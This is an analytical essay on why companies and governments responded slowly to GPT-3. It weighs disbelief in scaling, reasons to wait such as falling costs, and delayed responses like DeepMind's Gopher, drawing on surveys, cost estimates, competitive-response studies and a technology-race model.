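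If GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, a project with 100 times the compute would have cost about $500 million before any savings. The largest firms could have afforded that. But one reader objected that connecting 500,000 graphics processors was a very different challenge from connecting 500. Another pointed to carmakers, which had been slow to switch to electric cars even though they could easily have seen for fifteen years that these were the future.

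Nine months later, another reader noted that Google had published a model with many times more parameters than GPT-3, but nobody had publicly used anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed and called the original post "pretty 'shrill'". Jones still thought a model ten times larger was quite possible within 18 months, but one 100 times larger was very unlikely.

Jones had assumed that other people were reacting in roughly the same way, but knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, even in circles where people should have been primed to. Jones still thought that much larger projects were affordable, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets had proved "much harder than I thought". We would expect this if people had learned from GPT-3 without feeling any urgency, but also if the people with the budgets didn't believe that scaling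 would keep working.

In 2020, Gwern asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment and invest aggressively in scaling. On 26 October, 152 days after the paper by Gwern's count, no other model had come near GPT-3 or even exceeded the 17 billion parameters of the model Microsoft announced that February. Gwern blamed rivals' lack of conviction, since they had the money and staff.

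The count covers only "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Google was also building models that send each token through a small part of a much larger network, and Gwern left these out because their parameter totals are not comparable. That seems fair, but it means the count misses some of Google's work on scaling.

A bigger problem is that 152 days was too short a wait. Meta later built a model the size of GPT-3 in 78 days, then took about four months to publish it. At that pace, a rival that started work the day the GPT-3 paper came out would have announced its model after roughly 200 days, and Meta had two more years of published tools to work with. Gwern's count rules out a rival that already had a similar model and was ready to show it, but it is little evidence about who started one that summer. In October 2025, Gwern added the note "Roughly, yes" to the passage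 that asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race.

### Washington and London

The American government's advisers knew about GPT-3. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up under a 2018 law, delivered its final report in March 2021. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a background chapter in the report, says that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems whose text was "almost indistinguishable from human prose". A footnote to that sentence cites the GPT-3 paper.

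The commissioners used GPT-3 to illustrate how hard AI is to forecast, but they did not conclude, as Gwern had, that larger models would keep improving. They expected the next decade of research to be about incorporating existing knowledge, finding new ways of learning and making systems more robust. Their headings for the frontiers of the field, none of which was about scale, were human-AI teaming, novel ways of learning, edge computing (running AI on small local devices), reasoning and more general AI.

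According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the commission called for $40 billion for AI research and development as a "modest down payment" and envisaged hundreds of billions in federal spending eventually. Its stated reason was China, which it described as the first challenge to American technological dominance since the Second World War. GPT-3 was American, so it gave Washington a lead to protect rather than a rival to catch up with. The $40 billion was only a recommendation. Congress passed a law to coordinate federal AI research, the National AI Initiative Act, in January 2021, but its sponsors had introduced it in March 2020, two months before the GPT-3 paper.

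The UK Government published its *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year plan to make the country a "global AI superpower", sixteen months after the GPT-3 paper. Britain had catching up to do, but the strategy's chapters on investment and on spreading AI through the economy do not mention GPT-3. The breakthrough they highlight is AlphaFold, which the London company DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins.

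British officials had nevertheless made much of the case for a response. They wrote that access to computing power had been a dominant trend in AI breakthroughs of the past decade, and that Britain's infrastructure seemed to lag behind that of the United States, China, Japan and Germany. They also promised to "take seriously the possibility of AGI". Their main new step on compute was to commission a study of the country's needs, and the strategy included no plan to build a large language model.

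GPT-3 therefore provoked neither government in this period, so far as the public record goes. It is less clear that it was a full non-event for them. The American commissioners had learned that machines could write convincing prose, but there is little sign that they had learned the more important lesson about scale. (China's position was different. Cottier found that GPT-3 made up a larger share of searches there than in any other country, and Chinese and South Korean groups announced large models of their own in 2021.)

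The lack of reaction puzzled some people at the time. In December 2021 the forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen asked why governments did not seem to mind that several companies openly said they were trying to build AGI. Gooen wrote that a company announcing a private nuclear arsenal would get attention immediately, but with AGI there were "crickets". Obscurity was no longer a good excuse, since Bill Gates and Elon Musk had both discussed the dangers in public and a book on the subject had been a bestseller in 2014.

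Gooen assumed officials saw such claims as marketing, and many readers agreed that AGI was a pipe dream. Others thought governments were incompetent, or that AGI would arrive too gradually to give any one company a decisive lead. One reader compared AGI to colonising Mars, replacing national currencies with crypto and generating cheap power from fusion, all of which companies had promised without alarming or exciting governments much. Another replied that governments did take rockets and cryptocurrency seriously where they had practical effects, such as tax evasion, and ignored only the parts that seemed unlikely to happen.

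Gooen's account is useful only as evidence of how things looked 19 months after GPT-3. Gooen disclaimed any expertise in government and was asking why states did not fear these companies, rather than why they did not compete with them. Gooen also warned that official indifference could change "dramatically and quickly", particularly in the United States.

### The pandemic

GPT-3 appeared during the first wave of COVID-19, when ministers and officials had little time to spare. Gwern doubted in 2020 that anyone could talk seriously about "government projects in the shadow of coronavirus". The pandemic also influenced what governments wanted from AI, and GPT-3 had no obvious use in a health service. The UK Government's AI strategy devoted a full box to COVID-19, describing a system that forecast hospital admissions up to three weeks ahead and a database of more than 40,000 chest images.

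The pandemic is a good explanation for the silence in the summer of 2020 but a weaker one for 2021. By then the American commission had written a long report and asked for $40 billion, and Britain had produced a ten-year plan. Both governments were able to think about AI during the pandemic, but they mostly thought about other parts of AI. AlexNet and GPT-2 had also failed to provoke them, in years when there was no pandemic.

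## First view: rivals did not believe the result would extend

One explanation for the limited response to GPT-3 is that rivals did not think larger models would keep getting better. They could read that a very large language model had done well, but to justify spending much more on an even larger one, they had to believe it would be much better, and no paper about GPT-3 could prove that. On this view, p in the simple model (a rival's belief that its own effort will succeed) hardly rose, so pV stayed below C.

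The argument has four steps:

1. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, and anyone could read it.
2. What the paper meant for a rival depended on the scaling hypothesis, because the case for building something bigger rested on the trend continuing.
3. Most experts, and most of the people who set their budgets, rejected that hypothesis.
4. The paper therefore changed few minds among those who could have paid for a response.

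The first step is clearly true. The second is mostly true, although a rival might have wanted a copy of GPT-3 for its own sake. The third needs evidence.

### What researchers believed

The best evidence comes from two years later, when *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Only 17 per cent agreed that scaling up existing techniques, with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. More than 72 per cent thought the field focused too much on scale, and half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure.

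These researchers had certainly heard of the scaling hypothesis. When Michael and colleagues asked them to guess how many respondents would agree with the statement about scaling, the average guess was 47 per cent, nearly three times the actual share. By then they had had two years to think about GPT-3, so agreement in 2020 was probably no higher.

But the statement was extreme, and a rival could reject it and still think a model ten times larger was worth building. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, is one of the best-known believers in scaling. Even he predicted in 2025 that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what AI can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). In the 2022 survey, 57 per cent agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. The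 sample was also 73 per cent academic, while large firms had most of the money needed to match GPT-3.

There is less evidence about the people who set budgets. Andy Jones found them harder to persuade than expected, but that could mean they doubted the trend or that they had other priorities.

### One result, two readers

Bayes' rule shows how the same paper could persuade one reader and not another. A reader turns their prior belief in a claim into odds, multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and turns the result back into a probability.

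Suppose GPT-3's results are eight times as likely if much larger models will pay off as they are if such models won't. A sceptic who gives larger models a 2 per cent chance of paying off has odds of 2 to 98, or 0.0204. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 0.163, a probability of 14 per cent. A more open-minded reader who starts at 30 per cent has odds of 30 to 70, or 0.429. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 3.43, a probability of 77 per cent.

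If we treat this belief as p and set V at 20 and C at 10, each reader's expected gain is as follows.

| | Sceptic | Open-minded reader |
|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-3 | 2% × 20 = 0.4, no action | 30% × 20 = 6, no action |
| After GPT-3 | 14% × 20 = 2.8, no action | 77% × 20 = 15.4, action |
| After a second, equally strong result | 57% × 20 = 11.4, action | 96% × 20 = 19.2, action |

GPT-3 raised the sceptic's probability sevenfold, but the sceptic still needs a second independent result before acting. If disbelief was the main obstacle, we should therefore expect rivals to respond late, as evidence builds up, rather than never.

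Readers could also disagree about how strong the evidence was. Someone who thinks GPT-3's results are only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise their estimate of the claim's probability from 30 per cent to 46 per cent, which is still too low to act on. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told Ben Cottier that GPT-3 was not surprising but was "impressive from an engineering point of view". A reader who shared her view could admire the paper and hardly change their mind about what to build next.

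Readers seemed divided. *larger language models may disappoint you* describes nearly everyone as either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough, and says the second group often "don't seem like they're even paying attention". In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a follow-up from May 2022, Gwern suspected that many sceptics "just have not marinated enough in scaling results" to appreciate how much had changed since 2015.

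### Google Brain and DeepMind

The best-placed rivals were Google Brain, a research group inside Google, and DeepMind. Gwern pointed out that both had the means to match GPT-3. By OpenAI's estimate, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, had used about half as much compute as GPT-3. DeepMind was therefore willing to use compute on that scale for a project it believed in.

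Gwern thought Google Brain was too practical and short-term to spend heavily on a speculative idea. It did build very large models that use only part of the network at a time, but mostly because it expected to use them in products such as Google Translate.

In Gwern's view, DeepMind held a "weak scaling hypothesis". It expected to reach AGI by finding the right algorithms one at a time, each doing a different job, roughly like the parts of a mammal's brain. Each part could be scaled up once it was invented. Someone who thinks this way can accept every number in the GPT-3 paper and see no reason to change plans, because a language model is at most one of the parts.

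OpenAI was betting that simple designs would become generally capable if they were large enough. Gwern concluded that its competitors lacked "the courage of their convictions", but they apparently did not share OpenAI's conviction.

Gwern was an outsider, and his evidence was published work and the disdain for scaling that researchers expressed on Twitter. One reader replied that Google Brain had needed only half a year to build T5, a language model about eight times the size of GPT-2. The reader added that the T5 team had concluded that size was a key component of progress. This is hard to reconcile with general disbelief in scaling, although T5 was far smaller than GPT-3.

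Gwern introduced the argument with a remark by Sutskever, who had said that neural networks needed data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work, and that conviction was "the missing piece". But Sutskever was explaining why deep learning took until AlexNet to succeed, in an interview recorded before GPT-3 came out. He also thought the earlier doubts had been "pretty rational", because neural networks were not the best method for almost anything at the time. In his account, results on hard tests such as ImageNet settled the debate because nobody could deny them.

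Cottier reached a similar conclusion about Google and DeepMind with more evidence. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* draws on Cottier's case studies of nine models and on interviews or emails with about 30 experts. For most developers, the main obstacle to building something like GPT-3 was getting enough compute, followed by finding skilled engineers. Google and DeepMind already had both and could collect the data, but they seemed not to realize that such models were very useful or that the benefits of scaling were predictable.

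This finding supports the disbelief view less than it appears to, because Cottier was describing the two laboratories before the GPT-3 paper. He thought they built their own large models after GPT-3's success gave them the insight. Disbelief may therefore explain why OpenAI built a large model like GPT-3 first, but if Cottier is right, GPT-3 did a lot to dispel it. Sutskever's remark has the same limitation, because it also concerns the period before a convincing demonstration.

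Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on scaling by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. If that is about right, neither laboratory was very far from deciding to scale up anyway. But the estimate is weak. Cottier admitted knowing almost nothing about either laboratory's plans at the time, and warned that many of the study's main conclusions relied on argument and intuition rather than hard evidence.

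### Evidence that some rivals already believed

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues had started scaling up language models soon after he moved, before the GPT-3 paper. They wanted the models for research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, and their work led to Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3. Irving said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

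At least some people at DeepMind therefore believed before GPT-3 that larger language models were worth building. The push may have come from managers who had become convinced, from managers who now saw a competitor ahead of them, or both. Irving also did not specify whether the push was a response to the paper, the publicity that followed or earlier inside knowledge of the model. His testimony leaves open whether the people who controlled DeepMind's budget had disbelieved in scaling.

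Gwern also revised the picture in 2022, writing that both laboratories had "moved enormously towards scaling" since May 2020, DeepMind fairly quickly. Most of the researchers Michael and colleagues surveyed that year still rejected the strong claim about scaling, but the two laboratories had gone ahead anyway. The opinions of the few people who can approve a large project matter more than the average opinion in a field.

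AlexNet is also a difficulty for this view because it shows that disbelief can fade quickly. Many experts had doubted neural networks for decades, yet large firms were bidding for Hinton's company within about two months of the result.

However, a person could accept AlexNet quickly and the scaling hypothesis slowly without being inconsistent. AlexNet had already beaten the best conventional program by a wide margin, so a company could use the method immediately, even if larger networks turned out to be no better. In 2020, the case for a much larger language model depended on a forecast that no test could yet settle.

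### Governments and their advisers

A government could have ignored GPT-3 because nobody inside it understood the paper, or because the experts it asked were unimpressed. There is little direct evidence about how many officials could have judged such a paper in 2020. Only 4 per cent of respondents to Michael and colleagues' survey worked in government or at non-profits, so an official who wanted a specialist's opinion would probably have had to ask someone at a university or company. Most respondents thought the field already paid too much attention to scale.

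Governments also seem to have lacked people who could build such a model. No government laboratory was directly involved in the projects Cottier studied, though governments helped fund some of them. Cottier guessed that government laboratories would struggle to hire the necessary engineers because companies offered more money, prestige and freedom, and less bureaucracy.

Gwern was harsher about the American armed forces, claiming they did not even let their developers use TensorFlow or PyTorch, the standard free software for building neural networks. Gwern gave no source, and DARPA had started a deep learning programme in 2009.

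Three years after GPT-3, the former British prime minister Tony Blair and the former foreign secretary William Hague were still complaining that the country's institutions "are not configured to deal with science and technology". In *A New National Purpose*, published by the Tony Blair Institute in June 2023, they called for major changes in how government draws on expertise and receives advice. They were campaigning for reform and their complaint was general, so it is only weak evidence about how officials read one paper in 2020.

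The National Security Commission on AI looked to new methods rather than scale for progress, as did many of the researchers surveyed in 2022. Lack of expertise is a poor explanation for this, since Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its final report cited the GPT-3 paper. The commissioners may have understood expert opinion quite well and adopted its doubts about scale.

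The view fits Britain less well. The 2021 AI strategy accepted that compute mattered but included no plan to build a large language model. Officials may have doubted that scaling would keep working, but nothing in the strategy suggests that this was the reason.

### Available and absorbed information

If a rival did not believe that GPT-3's success would extend, then GPT-3 had little informational effect on that rival and was not strictly a non-event, which requires "large informational content." That phrase can mean either how much a reader could have learned from a result or how much the reader actually absorbed. GPT-3 made the same scaling curve available to everyone, but only people who already took scaling fairly seriously were likely to absorb its full meaning.

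Absorbed information is much harder to measure. We cannot infer disbelief from inaction and then use that disbelief to explain the inaction. Gwern suggested paying more attention to what researchers do than to what they say, since many called scaling obvious but few pursued it. To test whether disbelief explains why so few pursued it, though, we need separate evidence, such as surveys, internal documents or testimony like Irving's, and there is very little of it for the people who controlled budgets in 2020.

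Disbelief is also a weak reason for doing nothing when a project costs little relative to what it could gain. Cottier estimated that the compute for GPT-3 cost $49 million, including trial and error, with a 90 per cent interval of $15 million to $130 million. At that cost, a company that gave a similar project a 14 per cent chance of success should have gone ahead if success was worth more than $350 million. Even at a 2 per cent chance, success needed to be worth only about $2.5 billion, which is not much for a company of Google's size if the result might be a step towards AGI.

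Google's managers must therefore have put the chance very low, expected a smaller reward or thought they could safely wait. Gwern hints at the last of these, describing DeepMind as "fairly easygoing" because it believed competitors would find its talent and private code hard to match. OpenAI had little hope of beating DeepMind with DeepMind's own methods, so it had less to lose by betting on scale.

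## Second view: rivals had no reason to hurry

A company could accept the GPT-3 paper's findings, expect larger models to be better, and still reasonably do nothing for a year or two. GPT-3 had not yet earned much money or taken customers from anyone, and it posed no military threat. OpenAI had published the method, and chips were improving every year. A company that could build such a model later, more cheaply and with fewer mistakes, seemed to lose little by letting OpenAI go first.

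On this view, the rival in the p × V > C model has a high p but a low V, or expects C to fall. GPT-3 would then be a clear non-event. More evidence that scaling works should eventually move a sceptic, but a rival in no hurry will act only when the stakes rise or the price drops.

### When companies answer a competitor

Ming-Jer Chen, a management scholar, and his co-authors have studied why companies answer some of their competitors' moves and ignore others. In their framework, a company has to notice a move (awareness), think it worth answering (motivation) and have the means to answer it (capability). *Competitive tension* uses the framework to explain how much strain managers perceive between their firm and a rival, which depends on the two firms' relative size, how often the rival attacks and how capable it is of competing. In 2020 OpenAI was tiny next to Google and was only starting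 to sell anything, so Google's managers probably did not see it as much of a competitor.

Most of the evidence comes from American airlines. The researchers matched competitive moves, such as fare changes and new services, with rivals' responses. They measured how often an airline responded to moves that affected it, how long it took, and whether it copied the original move.

Chen and MacMillan (1992), in *Nonresponse and Delayed-Response to Competitive Moves*, found that airlines were more likely to respond when they depended heavily on the market under attack. They were also more likely to match the move, but took longer to do it. Moves that were hard to reverse generally had the opposite effects, perhaps because retaliation is unlikely to make an attacker abandon a move it can't easily undo.

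*Action Characteristics as Predictors of Competitive Responses* reports that strategic moves by airlines, and those that took a lot of work to carry out, drew fewer and slower responses than tactical ones. A fare cut is tactical, and a rival can copy it with little preparation. Airlines with a high stake in a market reacted slowly, though the researchers had expected them to defend it quickly.

A slow response is therefore poor evidence that a company had little at stake. Delay also seems to be common in other settings. *Response to Competitive Entry* (1998) describes a puzzling pattern in earlier studies that established firms were generally slow to react to new products, even when they only had to cut a price.

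Chen and Miller (1994), in *Competitive attack, retaliation and performance*, tested a version of the idea that a company responds to a rival only if it has awareness, motivation and capability, and found no support for it. An attack's visibility, the ease of answering it in kind, and the importance of the market to the rival could each raise the chance of retaliation separately. Attacks that were both visible and easy to answer were especially likely to provoke it. The p × V > C model is stricter, because a V of zero rules out action however high p is. Real companies seem to be less consistent than that, or they respond for reasons an outsider would not count.

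Chen, Venkataraman and colleagues (2002), in *The role of irreversibilities in competitive interaction*, distinguished an attacker's internal commitment to a move, which comes from organisational inertia, from its public commitment, which comes from the publicity the move receives. Internal commitment made rivals less likely to respond, and slower when they did, while public commitment had the opposite effect. OpenAI had organised much of its work around scaling but published the GPT-3 paper quietly, so we would expect a weak response on both counts.

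GPT-3 also took a lot of work to copy and did not yet affect a market that Google depended on. The airline findings would therefore predict few and slow responses, which is roughly what happened in 2020. But this is only an analogy, since an airline can tell within weeks whether it is losing passengers to a rival's cheap fares, and nobody could measure how much GPT-3 was hurting Google. In *Does Rivals' Innovation Matter?*, Chen, Tribbitt and Yang apply the framework to research spending, which is closer to GPT-3. They argue that a rival's heavy research spending makes a firm more aware of a threat and pushes it to launch more products. These effects depend on the two firms' relative size and performance and on how similar their strategies are.

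Managers also need a reason to disturb a business that is doing well. Miller and Chen (1994), in *Sources and Consequences of Competitive Inertia*, attribute airlines' inertia partly to managers' incentives to act and their awareness of the alternatives. There is a little evidence that this applied at Google. Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, told Ben Cottier that laboratories like Google's clearly had the resources to make an equivalent of GPT-3 even before OpenAI did, but "it's unclear to me whether it would have been a priority". Cottier thought Google was slow because it found scaling language models relatively uninteresting. That could mean its managers doubted the results or saw no use for them, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

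### What alarms a government

Governments do not compete for customers, so what counts for them is mostly whether a result looks like a threat. In *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma* (1958), the American political scientist J. David Singer put this as a formula:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

If a rival's capability or its intent to do harm is close to zero, so is the threat. British nuclear weapons could destroy American cities, but they do not worry Washington because nobody there thinks Britain would use them that way.

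Every major government had little to fear from GPT-3's capabilities, its developer's intentions, or both. The United States had no reason to fear a domestic company's intentions, and Britain had little reason to fear an American one's. Chinese officials had more cause for suspicion, but GPT-3 in 2020 was a program that wrote plausible text and often got facts wrong. Its most obvious hostile use was disinformation, and a government worried about that would want to detect fake text more than to build a larger model.

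Armies also tend to copy what has won wars. In *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), the political scientist João Resende-Santos studied why South American states rebuilt their armies on European lines. Chile had followed the French model, but in the 1880s, after Prussia had beaten France, it hired a German officer, Emil Körner, to reform its army. Brazil brought in a French mission in 1919, just after France and its allies had won the First World War. Victory is a convenient test for a general staff because it shows that a method works against an opponent trying to defeat it. GPT-3 had passed no such test, and it was unclear what an army would do with it.

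A milestone can alarm rivals without winning a war, though. Sputnik did, because Americans could easily connect a rocket that launched a satellite with one that carried a warhead. GPT-3 had no comparably obvious route to military use. Someone who thought it was a step towards AGI could have imagined a frightening one, but that required the kind of long-range forecast that most officials distrusted.

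### What a follower saved by waiting

The easiest way to quantify the case for waiting is to compare GPT-3 with OPT-175B, which Meta built to replicate it and published in May 2022. Cottier estimated what each project required, with 90 per cent intervals for the costs.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
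| Compute for the whole project | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

On the central estimates, Meta saved $43 million, or nearly 90 per cent. The intervals allow for a saving as small as $5 million (15 minus 10) or as large as $126 million (130 minus 4). Both totals include trial and error, which Cottier did not observe directly. He assumed, partly on one expert's advice, that a whole project uses two to five times as much compute as its final run.

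Better chips were the main reason for the saving. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips, while Meta used the newer A100. By late 2022 the A100 cost about the same to rent and could be up to six times as efficient. Meta also benefited from free software for splitting a large model across many chips. One of the packages, Nvidia's Megatron-LM, came with a paper in April 2021 that explained how to combine several ways of dividing up the work. An engineer who used Megatron-LM on another model told Cottier it was frustrating to work with but "really fast".

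A follower that waited slightly longer could have saved even more. In March 2022 DeepMind published evidence that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Using DeepMind's formula, Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, should predict text as well as GPT-3 with a third of the compute. The final training run would cost a developer with its own hardware about $290,000 (interval: $120,000 to $780,000). This is a rough guide, because a model that predicts text equally well may still do worse on particular tasks.

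Meta gave up two years by waiting. Over 24 months, $43 million works out to about $1.8 million a month, so waiting made financial sense if having the model sooner was worth less than that. For a start-up, this could easily be reason enough to wait. AI21 Labs, for example, had reportedly raised $34.5 million in total, less than Cottier's central estimate for GPT-3, before it announced its own large model in August 2021. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $182.5 billion for 2020, or roughly $43 million every two hours.

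The saving in compute is therefore a poor explanation for Google's patience, and the saving in engineers' time is a better one. If everyone on the core teams worked full time, GPT-3 took 2,300 person-days and OPT-175B took 858. Few people could train such models, and a manager who moved 25 of them onto a copy of GPT-3 had to take them off other work.

A company that waited also missed out on practice in building large models. By the time Meta published OPT-175B, matching GPT-3 no longer put a company near the front, because Google had announced PaLM, a clearly better model, a month earlier. Waiting suits a company that wants to use or study a technology much better than one that wants to lead. It also requires someone else to go first, since most of the knowledge that made OPT-175B cheaper came from people who had already built large models.

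### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race worse

A rival's urgency may also depend on how far behind it thinks it is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. They have advanced AI in mind, among other things, and quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will be "the ruler of the world".

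Each state starts with a fixed research capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus s. The state with the better performance is more likely to win, and the winner puts the technology to use. With probability s this goes well, and otherwise a disaster hits both states equally. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − η, where η (eta) measures enmity, or how much a state minds losing. A state's expected payoff is

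own s × chance of winning + (1 − η) × rival's s × chance of losing

Another parameter, decisiveness, measures how much a small lead in performance improves the odds of winning. When decisiveness is low, luck matters more. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare outcomes when neither state knows even its own capability, when each knows only its own, and when both capabilities are public.

Public information about capabilities makes states compete less if they find they are far apart, but makes them cut corners on safety to get ahead if they find they are close. The first effect is usually stronger, so a race is usually safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. The second is stronger, and public information more dangerous, when decisiveness (how much a performance lead improves a state's chance of winning) is high. In one of the paper's examples, the switch comes at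 a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning.

The arithmetic is simplest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins and both capabilities are public. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by η, up to 1. The results below use η = 0.9.

| Capability gap | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
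|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.90 or more | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0% |

If η is only 0.09, so that losing hardly matters, a gap of 0.09 is enough for the leader to be completely safe. States with little to lose do not race hard even when they are close, and this is the model's strongest support for the idea that GPT-3's rivals could relax.

The same model also gives a reason to doubt this view. By publishing the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI made much of its capability public. A distant rival could conclude that it had no hope of winning. But Google and DeepMind were close, and in the model close rivals compete harder if they care about the prize. People probably also disagreed about how decisive the race was. Someone who believed in scaling would think that extra spending reliably bought a better model, which makes a race decisive. Someone who expected progress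 to come from unpredictable new ideas would see less reason to rush. So a laboratory that understood GPT-3's full significance and was close enough to respond had a reason to hurry unless it thought the prize was small.

In the model, both states are already in the race and choose only how much safety to give up, so it does not directly explain why a company or government would stay out. The model also concerns a dangerous weapon, and few people in 2020 thought GPT-3 was one.

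Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States sped up its own missile production. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. In the paper's interpretation, the boast backfired because the Americans could not check it and a state that suspects it is weak takes more risks. Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, were technically able to build nuclear weapons but did not join a race in which everyone could see they were far behind.

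These examples fit the model but hardly test it. Argentina and Brazil had other reasons for restraint, including the threat of international retaliation. The paper also cites Sputnik as a public demonstration that revealed two close rivals to each other and set off a race, and says the launch surprised American policymakers. But American intelligence had forecast a Soviet satellite that year, so new information about capability cannot fully explain the reaction.

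### Whether waiting paid

Chen and MacMillan found that airlines that made a competitive move, or responded early to one, took market share from airlines that responded late or not at all. If AI companies are similar, Google was wrong to wait, even if waiting looked sensible in 2020.

The technical record offers more support for waiting. Cottier estimated that Google took about 18 months to produce a model better than GPT-3, but it caught up quickly once it tried, and by late 2022 it seemed to be putting more resources into scaling language models than either OpenAI or DeepMind. OpenAI's head start in research did not keep a rich competitor out, though its head start with customers may have been more valuable, judging by Google's alarm after ChatGPT. A company could have correctly expected to match the model later but misjudged what would happen to its market in the meantime.

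### Rivals that could not respond

Many organisations could not hurry. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, was aware of GPT-3 and badly wanted to replicate it, but did not have enough capability. It had no funding, two people did most of the work, and CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, donated the hardware. In February 2022 EleutherAI announced a model with 20 billion parameters, which was trained with about 30 per cent of GPT-3's compute and performed worse than GPT-3.

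A shortage of skilled staff also makes compute more expensive, as Cottier showed with a simple model. At 2022 prices, the bare calculations needed to train GPT-3 would have cost about $0.82 million on rented A100 chips running constantly at full speed. The actual cost is

$0.82 million × K × D ÷ U

where K is the project's total compute divided by that of its final run, D is the fraction of the full rental price the team pays, and U is the fraction of the chips' top speed it achieves. Cottier's examples work out like this.

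| Team | K | D | U | Cost of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own hardware | 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | $1.0 million |
| Start-up with four experienced engineers | 4 | 0.35 | 0.4 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with limited experience | 5 | 0.63 | 0.3 | $8.6 million |

The least experienced team pays almost nine times as much as the best one for the same AI model, because it wastes more runs, gets less out of each chip and pays more to rent it. In 2020, with older chips, it would have paid several times more again. Cottier was 70 per cent confident that the cost model's implications were roughly right, and invented plausible examples rather than using real budgets. Still, the examples help explain why Cottier found no academic group, very small company or independent collective that had matched GPT-3 on its own by September 2022.

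We therefore can't tell from a university's silence whether it felt any urgency. The claim that rivals chose to wait applies mainly to the few companies that had the chips and engineers, such as Google, and to governments that could have paid someone else to do the work. Cottier guessed that most states could afford the compute. Few had a team that could use it, but they didn't need their own. French state agencies later gave computing time worth an estimated $3.4 million to BLOOM, a large language model that the company Hugging Face developed with outside researchers. A worried government could have made a similar grant in 2020, though it would probably have needed to be several times larger.

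## Third view: rivals did respond, late and out of sight

On a third view, quite a lot happened after GPT-3, but people looking for a response missed most of it. Companies trained large models long before announcing them, and observers of government reactions mostly watched Washington and London. If this is right, there was less inaction than the first two views try to explain by disbelief or patience.

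The best evidence is Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. DeepMind trained it for 920 hours in November and December 2020, according to an appendix to *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021). It did not announce the model until December 2021, more than 18 months after the GPT-3 paper. When Gwern counted 152 days without a serious rival to GPT-3, on 26 October 2020, DeepMind was at most five weeks away from starting to train one.

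Gopher was also a large project. DeepMind trained it for 38 days on 4,096 of Google's own AI chips, using about 7,300 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. Roughly a quarter of Gopher's total went on recalculating intermediate results that would not fit in memory, but even without that it used about 1.5 times as much compute as GPT-3. Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81 per cent of the tasks with comparable results, though increasing model size helped less with logic and mathematics.

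For a year, DeepMind had an unannounced model bigger than GPT-3, and outsiders had no good way to tell whether it was keeping its work private or wasn't interested. Cottier thought it fairly common for laboratories to wait a while before announcing a finished model, and OpenAI had done so with GPT-3. A company that started work the day the GPT-3 paper came out, built its model as fast as Meta later did, and then waited a year, as DeepMind did, would not have announced it until August 2021.

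### What came after GPT-3

Announcements did start to pile up in 2021.

| Model | Builder | Parameters | Trained | Announced | State involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners (China) | 207 billion | Not known | April 2021 | State-sponsored Peng Cheng Lab took part |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | 204 billion; 82 billion in the paper | Not known | May 2021; paper in September | None known |
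| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of AI | 1.75 trillion, sparse | Not known | June 2021 | State-sponsored laboratory |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs (Israel) | 178 billion | Not known | August 2021 | None known |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia (US) | 530 billion | Not known | October 2021 | None known |
| Gopher | DeepMind (UK) | 280 billion | November–December 2020 | December 2021 | None known |
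| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | 260 billion | Not known | December 2021 | Peng Cheng Lab supplied compute |
| PaLM | Google (US) | 540 billion | Not known | April 2022 | None known |
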